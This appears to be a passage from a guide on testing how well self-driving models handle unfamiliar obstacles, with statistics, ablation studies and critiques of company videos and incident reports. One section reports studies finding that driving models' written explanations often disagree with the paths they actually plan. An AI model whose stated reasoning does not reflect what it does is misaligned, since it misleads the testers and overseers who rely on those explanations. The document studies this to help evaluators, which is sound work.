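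### Testing many obstacles and reporting the best

If a tester compares 17 classes at the 5% level and none has a real effect, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^17, or 58%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, here giving 0.0029. A class needs at least ten differing pairs, all going the same way, to reach that threshold. Most Fail2Drive classes appear to have only half that many pairs in total.

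Mallak and Maalouf used the Holm correction, which controls the same risk but detects more real effects. The tester sorts the *p*-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. With *p*-values of 0.004, 0.020 and 0.030 for deer, pigs and pushcarts, the thresholds are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.050, so all three results are significant. Bonferroni would compare every *p*-value with 0.017, so only the deer result would be significant.

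Picking out the best or worst result causes a similar error. Suppose a policy has an 80% chance of success in each run, whichever of 17 obstacles it faces, and the tester runs each obstacle five times. On average, between five and six obstacles will have a perfect score and one will score 40% or less. A developer could advertise the perfect scores, or a critic could cite the low one, even though the policy handles all 17 obstacles equally well. Anyone who notices a striking result should test that obstacle again and report only the new runs.

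A claim that requires every condition to pass needs no correction for multiple tests, because one lucky result cannot make the whole claim pass. The earlier pushcart claim is an example. In each of two kinds of light, it sets separate limits for the cart, the control and the gap between the cart and a bicycle (5 points). If the true gap is zero and 10% of pairs differ, about 250 pairs (500 runs) give an 80% chance of showing that the gap is under 5 points. Adding 153 control runs brings the total to 653 in each light, or about 1,300 in all, plus some on the empty road to measure normal speed. A simulator can do this easily. On a closed road, it would take more than 200 hours at ten minutes per run, so most closed-road tests will have to make a weaker claim.

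### Sample sizes by claim

The paired rows give an 80% chance of reaching the stated conclusion. For the rows about animals, the tester should define in advance what counts as passing with one animal, such as succeeding in five out of five runs.

| Claim | One observation | Number needed |
|---|---|---|
| The car can avoid this boar dummy | A run | 1 success |
| It avoids this dummy here in at least 90% of runs | A run | 29 with no failures |
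| It does so in at least 95% of runs | A run | 59 with no failures, or 153 with up to 3 |
| It does so in at least 99% of runs | A run | 299 with no failures |
| Its success rate is known to within 10 points | A run | 93 |
| Its success rate is known to within 5 points | A run | 381 |
| It does worse with boars than pedestrians, if the true gap is 20 points | A pair at a new place | 57, if 30% of pairs differ |
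| The same, if the true gap is 10 points | A pair at a new place | 155, if 20% differ |
| The same, if the true gap is 5 points | A pair at a new place | About 630, if 20% differ |
| It does at most 5 points worse with boars | A pair at a new place | About 250, if 10% differ and the true gap is zero |
| It passes with at least 90% of the animals on a list | An animal drawn at random from the list | 29, all passed |
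| The share of animals it passes with is known to within 10 points | An animal drawn at random from the list | 93 |
| A training method produces policies that generalise | A separately trained copy | At least 3, which give only a rough range |

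## Find out what the model reacted to

With enough runs, a tester can show that a car stops for a pushcart 95% of the time, but not why it stops. The model may have reacted to the cart, to the man pushing it, or to a van parked nearby in every run. If it reacted to the man or the van, the car may not stop for a cart on its own.

The tester can find out why the model behaved as it did by changing one feature of the scene at a time, comparing what the model detected with how it drove, or giving the planner the true positions of objects.

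### Change one feature at a time

The tester starts from a scene the model handles correctly, then removes a suspected cue but leaves the obstacle in place to see whether the model needs the cue. In a second test, the tester keeps the cue and moves the obstacle out of the way. If the car still swerves or brakes, the cue alone is enough to trigger the reaction.

In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) tested their own planner this way. PlanT 2.0 receives a list of objects, each with a box and a speed, so deleting a traffic cone only requires editing the list. Doing the same for a camera-based model would require altering every image convincingly. The researchers edited a standard CARLA construction site, which normally blocks the car's lane, and looked at the path the planner chose.

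| Edit | Correct response | What PlanT 2.0 planned |
|---|---|---|
| Move the site to the opposite lane | Carry on | A swerve, as if the site were still in its own lane |
| Move the site to the right of the car's lane | Carry on | A swerve |
| Remove the cones but leave the large warning sign | Go round | To carry on towards the sign |

The first two edits show that the planner did not check whether the site was in its way, and the third shows that it was reacting to the cones.

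These were open-loop tests on a few edited scenes, but Fail2Drive's closed-loop runs gave consistent results. In those runs, PlanT 2.0's score fell to zero without the cones, and the model swerved in response to a harmless mailbox that stood roughly where a cone would.

TransFuser++ failed instead when Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the main warning sign, but SimLingo's combined score dropped only from 75.74 to 56.12. SimLingo has no lidar, so they suspect that TransFuser++ had learned the pattern the construction site makes in lidar data. The two models differ in other ways too, so a more direct test would delete the sign from the lidar data but leave it in the camera image, and then do the reverse. The class also has so few pairs of routes that each of these results may come from just one or two places.

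If a model fails after the tester edits the cones out of a construction site, it may have relied on the cones, or it may have failed because a site without cones is unfamiliar. The tester can check this by removing something less important instead, such as a barrier at the far end. If the model succeeds without the barrier but fails without the cones, it probably relies on the cones. Replacing the cones with bins of the same size would then show whether it relies on cones in particular or on any small objects in a row.

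### Vary the car's position as well

A shortcut can also come from the car's own heading. In the PlanT 2.0 study, Gerstenecker and colleagues rotated the car on the spot in four scenes where oncoming traffic made it unsafe to go round an obstacle. Once the car pointed about 10 to 15 degrees away from its lane, the planned speed jumped to normal driving speed despite the traffic. The rule-based driver that produced the training data had only pulled out when the road was clear, so the planner had learned to treat a turned car as a sign of a clear road. A policy with this shortcut could begin to pass a pushcart safely and then fail to react to an approaching car.

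The researchers also varied the car's distance from a construction site. PlanT 2.0 planned a good path round the site from a moderate distance, but from close up it did not make the lane change any steeper, so its path ran into the site.

In another scene, a parked car pulls out in front of the test car. PlanT 2.0 planned to slow down before the parked car had moved, apparently because the arrangement of parked cars resembled one from its training. But when the researchers placed the test car less than 6 metres away, the model planned to drive on at 36 km/h. A tester who tried only the longer distance might have concluded that the model anticipated the danger. Tests with a pushcart should therefore use several starting distances and angles, including some that a careful driver would rarely reach.

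### Legs, height and unfamiliar shapes

HiP-AD and TransFuser++ may have learned to recognise pedestrians partly by their legs, which would explain why they did better with Fail2Drive's deer and zebras than with its pigs and crocodiles. HiP-AD's detections support this explanation. It was more likely to label an animal as a pedestrian when the animal's legs were clearly visible, and it placed the bounding box around the legs.

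But deer and zebras are also taller than pigs and crocodiles, and Gerstenecker and colleagues give no separate scores for each species. To separate the effects of legs and height, a tester could enlarge the pig to the height of a deer. If the model now brakes for it, height matters. The tester could also hide the deer's legs behind a low bank of grass and see whether the model stops braking, which would show that legs matter. Either way, a good result with deer would be a poor guide to how the model handles a boar, which is shorter and has shorter legs.

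The models did much worse when they had to steer round an unfamiliar object. Fail2Drive blocks the lane with objects that CARLA's standard scenarios do not use as obstacles. The four strongest models had these combined scores:

| Model | Combined score with unfamiliar objects in the lane |
|---|---|
| HiP-AD | 11.44 |
| PlanT 2.0 | 11.73 |
| SimLingo | 11.90 |
| TransFuser++ | 22.78 |

The objects were often large and easy to see, so a general rule such as "do not drive into occupied space" should have worked here if the models had learned one. Gerstenecker and colleagues conclude that the models change lanes only for the cones, signs and vehicles that appeared in their training data. The difficulty of the manoeuvre partly explains the low scores, since the same models often failed to get round familiar obstacles too.

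### Compare detection with action

When a car hits something, the tester can trace the obstacle through the sensor data, the model's detections and the planned path. Fail2Drive has examples of failures at different stages.

| Model and situation | Visible in the sensor data? | Detected? | Safe plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++, unfamiliar objects in its lane | Yes, in both camera and lidar | No | No |
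| HiP-AD, a pig or crocodile | Yes | Often missed or mislabelled | Often not |
| TransFuser++, a vehicle across the whole road | Yes | Yes | No, it planned to drive at full speed |
| TransFuser++, a car parked at an odd angle | Yes | Yes, but facing the wrong way | Sometimes |

Each kind of failure needs a different remedy. The unfamiliar objects already stood out clearly in TransFuser++'s lidar data, so a better lidar sensor would not help with them. The model had also drawn a box around the vehicle across the road, so that failure would not be fixed by better detection. It had never needed to stop and wait, because CARLA's training scenes always leave a way past an obstacle. TransFuser++ still coped better with blocked roads than the other three models did, though its combined score fell by 26.7%.

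The tester should treat these boxes with some caution, because TransFuser++ produces its detections and its path as separate outputs of the same network. A box shows that the network has information about the object, but the part that plans the path may not use it. The planner may also have information about an object that gets no box.

The models tested in Fail2Drive evidently had a basic problem with completely blocked roads, but a tester could easily blame the pictures on the walls instead. In four of the five wall scenarios, the wall carries a full-size picture of a road. In one run, SimLingo planned a path along the printed road and identified a vehicle in the picture. However, the four strongest models also failed at the fifth wall, which is plain brick, and PlanT 2.0 receives no camera images, so the pictures cannot have affected it. For other models, the pictures may have added to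 the problem.

### Give the planner the true positions

If a planner fails even when given the true positions of objects, poor detection cannot fully explain the failure. PlanT 2.0 received these positions but handled unfamiliar objects in the lane no better than HiP-AD and SimLingo, which had to detect them from camera images.

The tester has to check which objects the planner receives. In training, PlanT 2.0 received static objects only from construction sites, and pedestrians only while they were moving. The developers left out stationary pedestrians because the planner would wait for them to cross, while the simulator would not move them until the car came closer. If the Fail2Drive runs used the same filter, a pedestrian who stopped in the road would have been missing from the planner's input, and a collision would not show whether it plans well. A man who stops in the lane with his pushcart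 could be missing for the same reason. At least some unfamiliar objects reached the planner, since PlanT 2.0 reacted to the mailbox.

Comparing PlanT 2.0 with a camera-based model also doesn't show whether the camera-based model's own planner would do better with perfect information. *AutoAgent0* comes closer to testing this. The researchers started with the driving model SparseDriveV2 and added the parts of their system one at a time. The results are averages over Fail2Drive's familiar and new routes.

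| Version | Success rate | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| SparseDriveV2 alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With a check that rejects unsafe paths | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With better detection as well | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With a search for another manoeuvre as well | 83.4% | 0.145 |
| The same, but with true object positions | 90.3% | 0.110 |

Rejecting unsafe paths prevented most collisions but left the car unable to finish many routes. Better detection and searching for another manoeuvre each raised the success rate by roughly 10 points. Using true positions instead of detected ones raised it by another 7 points, so imperfect detection had caused some of the remaining failures. Even then, nearly one route in ten failed. According to the paper, better detection mainly helped with missed pedestrians and animals, while the search helped most with blocked roads. This matches what happened to HiP-AD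 with pigs and to TransFuser++ with the vehicle across the road.

Huang and colleagues found that manoeuvres played a larger role on 62 routes from Bench2Drive. AutoMoT alone succeeded on 39 of them, and adding their perception tools and a safety filter raised this to 41. The full system, which also calculates manoeuvres from an obstacle's measured size and the free space beside it, succeeded on 60. The routes covered familiar types of situation, and the researchers had deliberately included 18 on which AutoMoT did badly.

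### Why a correct description is weak evidence

Some driving models describe the scene before they act. A model may output "a man is pushing a cart across the lane, so I will slow down" and then not slow down, or it may slow down for reasons unrelated to those words. The description alone therefore doesn't show that the model understood the danger.

SimLingo's descriptions can be wrong in scenarios where it often crashes. In one Fail2Drive scenario, a small group of pedestrians walks along the lane ahead. SimLingo's combined score fell from 98.50 on the empty road to 19.68, and it collided in 87% of cases. It often described itself as following a car or cyclist that did not exist. It probably learned these phrases from training scenes where slow traffic ahead was usually a vehicle.

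A model can also give a correct description and still drive badly. Gao and colleagues show a case in which SimLingo correctly described the need to slow down for a vehicle ahead, but braked too late and hit it. They chose this example to show the advantages of their own model, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens.

Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, measured how often a model's words and actions disagree. They built a dataset, KITScenes LongTail, from 1,000 real nine-second recordings made in and around Karlsruhe, Heidelberg, Mannheim and the Black Forest. It includes road closures, accidents, construction sites, bad weather and night driving, but its listed scenario types do not include animals or pushcarts.

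Ten models each generated an explanation of the planned driving, then a path for the next five seconds. A text classifier extracted four actions from each explanation: steering and acceleration for the first three seconds and for the last two. The researchers compared these actions with the planned path. At least one action differed from the path in 50% to 97% of scenarios, depending on the model.

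That range overstates the disagreement, because a scenario counts as a mismatch if even one of its four actions differs. If each action matched independently 80% of the time, all four would match in only 41% of scenarios. Individual actions matched between 50% and 77% of the time on average, so there was still a lot of disagreement.

The researchers next tested whether the words influenced the path. They removed the reasoning from the four models built for driving and scored the planned paths from 0 (a crash) to 10 (a path like an expert's). They also used a simple model of how a car moves to turn each model's stated actions into a path, and checked which path scored higher.

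| Model | All four actions agree | Stated actions score higher, when the two scores differ | Score with reasoning | Score without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 28.6% | 86.0% | 3.13 | 3.30 |
| OneVL | 39.1% | 80.0% | 3.91 | 3.85 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 15.9% | 46.2% | 4.69 | 4.81 |
| Alpamayo 2 | 14.0% | 37.9% | 5.06 | 5.10 |

Removing the reasoning barely changed the scores. For the two Alpamayo models, the researchers also made the text increasingly random until it was nonsense, and the planned paths stayed mostly sensible. OneVL's text cannot influence the planned path, because a separate component writes the text and the planner never receives it.

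For eight of the ten models, following the stated actions would have improved the average score. Wagner and colleagues take this as a reason to trust the explanations more than people usually do. But if a model's stated actions are usually better than its driving, a correct description of a pushcart makes the car look safer to a tester than it is.

The test was open-loop, so it cannot show how many of these disagreements would have led to a crash. However, the path score correlates moderately with closed-loop driving scores (0.59, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

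Generated text does affect how some models drive. Ling and colleagues ran SimLingo repeatedly on each Bench2Drive route, with and without its generated text. The text improved the driving on 14.5% of routes, made it worse on 23.6% and had no clear effect on the rest. So the tester has to measure how the text affects each model.

If the model's description feeds into the planner, the tester can swap descriptions between scenes. Suppose the camera shows a man with a pushcart in the lane, but the tester replaces the description with "the road is clear". If the model still plans to stop, it is reacting to the image. The tester can then pair the pushcart description with an image of an empty road. If the model plans to stop there too, the description can also make it brake, and a false one could cause a needless stop.

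Even a model that always acts on its own descriptions may produce them for the wrong reason. It might output "pushcart" whenever the scene contains a man leaning forward with his arms out. The tester should therefore remove the cart, keep the man, and check whether the description changes.

### Do these shortcuts come from CARLA?

A developer of a commercial system could object that models trained in CARLA will inevitably learn shortcuts. The simulator has few kinds of obstacle, and the example drives come from a rule-based program, so cones beside a construction site were always followed by a lane change. A commercial fleet records roadworks with and without cones, cones stacked on the pavement, and thousands of drivers who each steer a little differently. A model that reacted only to cones would make many errors on such data, and training would correct them.

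The objection is a good one, and the PlanT 2.0 study partly supports it. Gerstenecker and colleagues attribute most of the failures they found to the narrow range of obstacles and the repetitive demonstrations, and they accept that some failures may be specific to CARLA. They expect a wider range of obstacles to help but did not test this. Testing it would take little compute, since PlanT 2.0 trains in about six hours on two ordinary graphics cards. A researcher could train copies on 5, 20 and 80 kinds of obstacle, keep the total amount of data the same, and test every copy on kinds that were in none of the training sets.

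The objection is most convincing for blocked roads. Human drivers stop behind fallen trees, broken-down lorries and flocks of sheep, so a large fleet will have recorded many examples of stopping and waiting, which CARLA's training scenes lack.

The evidence on larger datasets is mixed. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) trained planners on increasing numbers of CARLA scenes. Improvement slowed after about 8,000 scenes for planners that predict a single path, but not for a diffusion planner, which can represent several possible paths. The extra scenes appear to have contained more of the same kinds of situation, so the study shows the effect of adding more data but little about the effect of adding variety.

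*OpenLongTail* (2026) converted ordinary single-camera videos into training data for driving policies, then tested the policies on rare events in a closed-loop simulator. The added videos made the policies more robust, but how much they helped depended on how closely they matched the test events. More footage of city traffic may therefore do little to prepare a car for a boar on a country road.

Pretraining on web images and text has not reliably closed the gap either, as SimLingo's large fall in Fail2Drive showed. In the comparison by Wagner and colleagues, Alpamayo 2, which reasons in words while driving, scored 5.06 on the rare scenarios, well above the conventional end-to-end models UniAD (3.29) and DMAD (3.52). AutoVLA also reasons in words but scored only 3.13. Alpamayo 2 kept its lead when the researchers removed its reasoning, so the reasoning cannot be the cause. Its training data,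 size or pretraining could be, but the study did not compare models that differed in only one of these.

Training on real images does not prevent the problem. ReCogDrive barely reacted to animals in real driving images until researchers fine-tuned it on other obstacles. This suggests that the failure is not limited to CARLA models, but also that a modest amount of the right training can help a great deal. openpilot's model, which learned from real video, still learned a shortcut based on the distortion in its simulated images.

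None of these studies tested a production car's driving software, so they cannot show which shortcuts a commercial model uses. They show that a model can drive well in familiar situations while relying on a cue as narrow as a row of cones, and ordinary test scores will not reveal that reliance.

Real data also contains correlations, especially for rare obstacles. Most recorded deer probably appear on country roads, at dusk or at night, and often near a warning sign. Almost every moving pushcart has a person behind it. A fleet may record enough roadworks for a model to learn that cones don't always mean a lane change, but too few deer in city streets at noon for it to learn that deer aren't confined to dark country roads. A tester of a commercial model should therefore start with scenes that separate the obstacle from what usually accompanies it: a deer in a city street by day, a dark country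 road with a warning sign and no deer, and a pushcart rolling into the lane with nobody behind it.

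## Judge demonstration videos, company claims and incident reports

Outsiders can seldom run the tests described so far, so they usually have to judge a video, a press release or a news report about a collision. A genuine clip of a car stopping for a boar proves that such a stop is possible, but it doesn't show how often the car would stop or whether the model generalised. The model may have been trained on boars, or an emergency braking system may have stopped the car.

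### How much a selected clip is worth

The value of a clip as evidence depends on how many attempts the developer made. Suppose a good model avoids a dummy boar in 95% of runs and a poor one in 20%. If the developer announces a single attempt in advance, a success is 0.95 / 0.20 = 4.75 times as likely with the good model as with the poor one. If the developer can film *n* attempts and publish any success, the poor model will produce at least one with probability 1 − 0.8^*n*.

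| Attempts filmed | Chance that the good model supplies a successful clip | Chance that the poor model does | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 20% | 4.75 |
| 5 | Almost 100% | 67% | 1.49 |
| 20 | Almost 100% | 99% | 1.01 |

After 20 attempts, the clip barely helps viewers tell the two models apart. Viewers who don't know the number of attempts can't tell which row applies. Selection can also make the good model look bad, since a critic who films 20 of its runs has a 64% chance of recording at least one failure.

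### Tesla's 2016 video

In October 2016 Tesla released a video of a Model X driving from a house in Menlo Park, California, to the company's headquarters in Palo Alto. According to the caption, the person in the driver's seat is there only for legal reasons and "is not doing anything".

Ashok Elluswamy, then director of Tesla's Autopilot software, later explained under oath how his team had made the video. *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies*, a Reuters story published by KSL, quotes the transcript. The team had chosen the route in advance and used a 3D map of it. Drivers took control during test runs, and one car hit a fence in Tesla's car park when the team tried to show it parking with nobody inside. Asked whether the video showed what a production Tesla could do at the time, Elluswamy answered, "It does not." He said the team had meant to portray what Tesla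 could build into the system.

The testimony about interventions concerns the test runs, so the caption may have been accurate for the take that Tesla published. It still misled viewers, who did not know about the failed attempts or the map and could reasonably assume that customers' cars had the same software. Musk had reportedly told staff that the message would be about future abilities but, as The Drive points out, the caption describes the system in the present tense.

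The map alone rules out the video as evidence about unfamiliar roads. The video is even weaker evidence about unfamiliar obstacles, because a team that rehearses a route can learn what usually stands beside it and film again if something unexpected appears.

### The painted wall

In March 2025 the YouTuber Mark Rober, a former NASA engineer, published a video in which a Tesla Model Y drove through a wall painted to look like the road ahead. *Another YouTuber Attempted To Fool Tesla's FSD With A Fake Wall* (Dnistran, 2025) lists the main objections. Rober had used Autopilot, Tesla's basic driver-assistance system, rather than the more capable Full Self-Driving (FSD). He had filmed more than one take, and the lidar maker Luminar had supplied a car for the video.

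Another YouTuber, Kevin Paffrath, alleged that Rober had switched Autopilot off just before the impact and that Luminar was paying him, according to Futurism. Rober then posted raw footage. NDTV quotes him as saying that he did not know why the system disengaged 17 frames before the car hit the wall, but that his feet were not on either pedal.

If the footage ran at 30 frames per second, 17 frames lasted 0.57 seconds. A car at 50 km/h covers about 8 metres in that time and needs about 23 metres to stop under the assumptions used earlier. Autopilot was therefore still on when the car should have begun to brake, so the late disengagement does not explain the failure. The objection that the test used the wrong system is more serious, because testing Autopilot does not show how FSD would perform.

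Kyle Paul, also a YouTuber, repeated the test on a closed course with FSD switched on.

| Test | Car | Software | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rober | Model Y | Autopilot | Drove through the wall |
| Paul | Model Y with the older Hardware 3 computer | FSD 12.5.4.2 | Paul had to brake in every run |
| Paul | Cybertruck with the newer Hardware 4 computer | FSD 13.2.8 | Stopped by itself in every run |

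Paul's test is better evidence than Rober's because Paul names the software versions and repeats the runs. It shows that this Cybertruck could stop for the wall, but not which improvement was responsible. Compared with the Model Y, the Cybertruck had a different body, better cameras, a faster computer and newer software, and MotorBiscuit reports that its runs took place in the evening. The painted road may have matched the real one less well as the light faded. Running the Cybertruck in the afternoon and the Model Y in the evening would have tested whether the light affected the results.

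Dnistran describes the Cybertruck's runs only as "several". If there were three, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be 63%.

Paul's interventions in the Model Y were sensible, since a truck was holding up the wall, but because of them we can't tell whether the car would have braked at the last moment. To find out, a tester can mark the last point at which the car could still stop, and let the driver brake only after the car has passed that point. The wall would then have to be soft enough to hit.

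Both YouTubers tested a disguised obstacle. A model that fails to detect a wall painted like a road may still detect a pushcart, which doesn't look like a road. Repeating the runs with a plain wall would show how much the disguise mattered.

### New cities, a new truck and a small robot

Developers often use "generalise" for kinds of novelty that have little to do with obstacles. *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025), by the British company Wayve, describes its tour of 90 cities with a single driving model. Waabi (2026), a developer of self-driving trucks, announced that its model could drive a truck it had not trained on. In *VLA-R*, Seong, Moon and colleagues (2025) tested a small wheeled robot on rough ground, partly with objects they describe as unseen.

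| Claim | What was new | Amount of driving reported | Failures reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wayve | The city | Over 10,000 hours | No figure |
| Waabi | The truck | No figure | No interventions |
| Seong and colleagues | The place, and some objects | 70 encounters with obstacles in the new place | 7% ended in a collision |

#### Wayve's roadshow

Wayve lacked any data for only about 13 of the 90 cities (14%), although its title suggests that the model had no experience of any of them. For another 47%, it had a small amount of data from carmakers or other companies. Together these groups make up 61% of the cities, so they probably account for nearly all of the 62% where Wayve's own test fleet had never driven.

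The tour later passed 500 cities. In a funding announcement, Wayve (2026) states that it had no local data for 219 of them, less than 10 kilometres of driving for 260, and less than 100 kilometres for a further 81. These figures add up to 560, so either the tour covered at least that many cities or the 260 include the 219. Either way, the share with no local data was much larger than in the first 90 cities.

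Wayve calls the whole tour "zero-shot" because it did not fine-tune the model for any city. A city therefore counts as zero-shot even if the general training data include 90 kilometres of its streets. Wayve's example of a new situation is a hairpin bend in the Swiss Alps, which is a new road layout, not a new obstacle.

A human supervised all 10,000 hours, and neither announcement gives the number of interventions. The published figures would fit either 10,000 interventions (one per hour) or ten (one per thousand hours). Even a low number would need some explanation, because a cautious supervisor may intervene before the car can react.

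Earlier results from the United States suggest that Wayve's model needed local data to approach its British performance. EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* reports that the model reached a level comparable to its British one after training on 500 hours of American driving, collected over eight weeks. James (2025), in *Wayve's latest data makes the case for generalizable AI driving*, describes the result more cautiously as "approaching" British levels.

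In September 2026 Wayve and Uber began offering rides to the public in London. Wayve (2026) describes the rides as supervised, so a completed ride is not evidence that the model drove the whole way without help.

#### What an intervention rate would add

California requires companies that test automated cars there to report each time a safety driver takes over because of a technical failure or another concern. The state publishes the reports, while Wayve's announcements don't include figures of this kind. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog calculated averages from the reports for the year to November 2025.

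| Company | Test miles | Interventions | Miles per intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

These rates are a poor basis for ranking the companies. California's Department of Motor Vehicles warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) that the reports are not designed for comparing companies. They leave out simulation, private roads, testing in other states, and driver-assistance systems that require a human to watch the road throughout (those below Level 3).

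An overall intervention rate can also hide complete failure with a rare obstacle. Suppose a car meets a deer in its lane once every 200,000 miles and needs an intervention every time. That adds 0.5 interventions per 100,000 miles. Waymo's average was already 5.2, so nobody could detect the problem from the overall rate. To support a claim about deer, a developer has to publish how many deer its cars met and what happened each time.

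#### Waabi's new truck

Waabi trained its model to drive a Peterbilt 579, then installed it in a Volvo VNL Autonomous, which has different sensors, controls and dimensions. Waabi reports that it used no new real or simulated data and no fine-tuning, and that the Volvo drove on highways and city streets "without human intervention since the very first mile".

Waabi states more clearly than Wayve what was absent from training, and the result would be useful to a truck maker. But Waabi does not state how far the Volvo drove. By the 3/*n* rule, the true rate could be as high as one intervention every 33 miles after 100 miles without one, or one every 3,300 miles after 10,000.

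Waabi presents the Volvo as an example of generalisation to new vehicles, which it distinguishes from generalisation to new environments and behaviour. The result therefore gives no direct evidence about how the truck would respond to a boar.

#### VLA-R's bricks and stumps

VLA-R is closer to a test of unseen obstacles. Its robot uses a pretrained detector that accepts written prompts, including the word "obstacle", so it can mark an object it has no specific name for. The researchers trained the part that chooses the robot's path on about two hours of manual driving. The robot avoided a collision in 93% of 70 encounters in a dense wood where they had collected no training data, and in 96% of 117 encounters on rough ground of a kind it had trained on.

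Those percentages measure how well the robot performed in a new place. For new objects, such as bricks and stone structures, Seong and colleagues show examples of the robot choosing a suitable path but give no separate success rate. These objects may not have been very new, because the training terrain contained rocks and stumps and the detector had been trained on many other images before the project began.

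In both settings, every method's success rate is consistent with exactly five collisions, for example 5 in 117, 5 in 70 and 5 in 40 encounters, so the researchers seem to have stopped each trial at the fifth collision. If so, the number of encounters gives no information beyond the success rate, although they treat a high number as a sign of better exploration. The best rival method avoided collisions in 88% of its encounters in the wood. With only five collisions each, the difference between 93% and 88% could easily be due to chance.

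The study measures real driving, and the robot's decisions affected what it met next. But a small robot that can turn on the spot has an easier task than a car at 80 km/h, and none of the reported objects ran across its path. To test the claim about new objects, the researchers could exclude bricks from all the driving data, place them on familiar ground, and count collisions with them separately.

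### Waymo's collisions with chains and gates

Waymo's cars collided 16 times with chains, gates and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024. The collisions led Waymo to recall the software in 1,212 vehicles. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) records no injuries. The regulator NHTSA had cited seven of the collisions in its investigation, and Waymo told the agency about the other nine.

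The report attributes the collisions to how the system detected the barriers or how it responded to them. A car could fail to detect a thin chain in time, or detect a gate and wrongly plan to pass. Without a breakdown of the 16 cases, outsiders cannot tell which fault was more common.

We also can't conclude that the barriers were unseen. Waymo says its own safety process had identified them as a problem before NHTSA began its investigation. Its training data may have contained many gates. The cars may have failed because chains are thin, because most gates in the recordings were open, or because the model had too few examples of drivers stopping for such barriers.

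The report also lacks an exposure count, the number of times the cars met such a barrier. Sixteen collisions would be a failure rate of 50% in 32 encounters, but 0.01% in 160,000. Total mileage would help only a little, because a fleet that drives mostly on public streets may meet far fewer chains per mile than one that often enters private car parks.

Waymo installed the corrected software between 7 November and 26 December 2024, months before it filed the recall in May 2025. An incident report can therefore describe a model that is no longer on the road. The last of the 16 collisions happened on 11 December, during the update, and Waymo does not state which version that car was running.

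Waymo describes the improvement as significant but gives no figure. An outsider could check roughly using the earlier collision rate. Sixteen collisions in about 24 months is one every month and a half. At that rate, four and a half months would bring three collisions on average, and the chance of having none would be *e*^−3, or about 5%. Having no collisions over that period would be fairly good evidence of an improvement, provided the cars still met barriers as often as before.

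### Cats, dogs and a duck

News reports about animals contain even less information. In 2025 a Waymo car killed a nine-year-old cat in San Francisco's Mission District, and in September of that year a Tesla Model Y hit a dog that had run into a street in Austin at night. Linternaute's *Elon Musk dit que Tesla travaille à empêcher les robotaxis de renverser* (2026) mentions both cases and notes that Waymo's lidar did not prevent the cat's death.

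The reports do not show that either collision happened because the animal was unfamiliar to the driving model. Cats and dogs are common in cities, and Waymo's public dataset has a label for ground animals, so the company had at least some footage of them. To judge the cat's death, an investigator would need to know where the cat was before the car moved. If it was beside a wheel or under the car, the sensors may have had no view of it. For the dog, the investigator would need to know how far it was from the car when it entered the road, since no driver can stop for an animal that appears too close.

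In 2026 a car from the developer Avride killed a duck near a park lake in Austin. *Self-Driving Car Runs Down Mother Duck Taking Care of Her Eggs* (Landymore, 2026) quotes a resident who said the car "didn't slow down or hesitate at all". The resident also said that the person in the driver's seat did not have their hands on the wheel and that the car had run a stop sign. Avride replied that, according to its data, the car stopped completely at all the relevant signs.

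The resident's account and Avride's data conflict about the stop sign, and Avride has not released a log that would let outsiders check either one. The log could also show whether the system detected the duck and whether the person in the car had touched the controls.

#### Grey cats at night

On 3 October 2026 Elon Musk gave a reason why Tesla's robotaxis in Austin do not yet run all night. He wrote that the company was "trying to avoid grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark", in a post quoted in Potter's *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night*.

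Some coverage went further than Musk's post. Popa's (2026) headline, *Musk says Tesla's robotaxis still cannot reliably see pets at night*, presents a goal as an admission of failure, and Linternaute's French version of the quotation adds black kittens. Musk's words are good evidence that Tesla regards the problem as unsolved, but he gave no failure rate and no number of cats hit, missed or avoided.

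They also suggest that the difficulty is low contrast rather than an unfamiliar class, since Tesla's engineers evidently know about cats. Potter explains that a camera has trouble distinguishing a grey animal from the road under weak street lighting, and reports that NHTSA is investigating 3.2 million Teslas over crashes in poor visibility.

Size makes the task harder. A cat 25 centimetres tall and 30 metres away would be only about ten pixels high in the nuScenes camera described earlier. A tester could separate size, contrast and class by using objects of the same height. The results might look like this, with invented figures:

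| Object, 25 cm tall | Avoided by day | Avoided at night |
|---|---|---|
| Orange traffic cone | 96% | 90% |
| The same cone, painted grey | 94% | 41% |
| Pale cat dummy | 93% | 84% |
| Grey cat dummy | 92% | 38% |

At night, painting the cone grey lowers its rate by 49 percentage points. The grey cat does 46 points worse than the pale cat but only 3 points worse than the grey cone. Most of the problem in this example is contrast, so adding thousands of daytime pictures of cats to the training data would probably do little to solve it.

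### Which animal strikes get counted

A collision that kills a popular neighbourhood cat is much more likely to appear in the news than one that kills a rat or a pigeon. News reports are therefore not a reliable count of the animals that cars have hit, let alone of those they avoided.

California's intervention reports are incomplete. According to the California DMV, companies don't have to file them for driving under a deployment permit, which covers services that have moved beyond testing. During testing, a collision with an animal appears in these reports only if a driver also took over.

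The department proposes to replace the intervention reports with other measures, including system failures, stranded vehicles and hard braking, alongside crash reports that follow NHTSA's federal rules. The listed measures do not include a count of animals hit. On roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more, companies would report braking during tests that exceeds 5 m/s² for at least half a second and cuts the vehicle's speed by at least 3 m/s.

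This braking measure would count some successful stops for deer. It would miss a car that ran over a duck without slowing down, and any event on a street with a lower speed limit. Crash reports may also omit the duck collision if it causes no damage and nobody at the company notices it.

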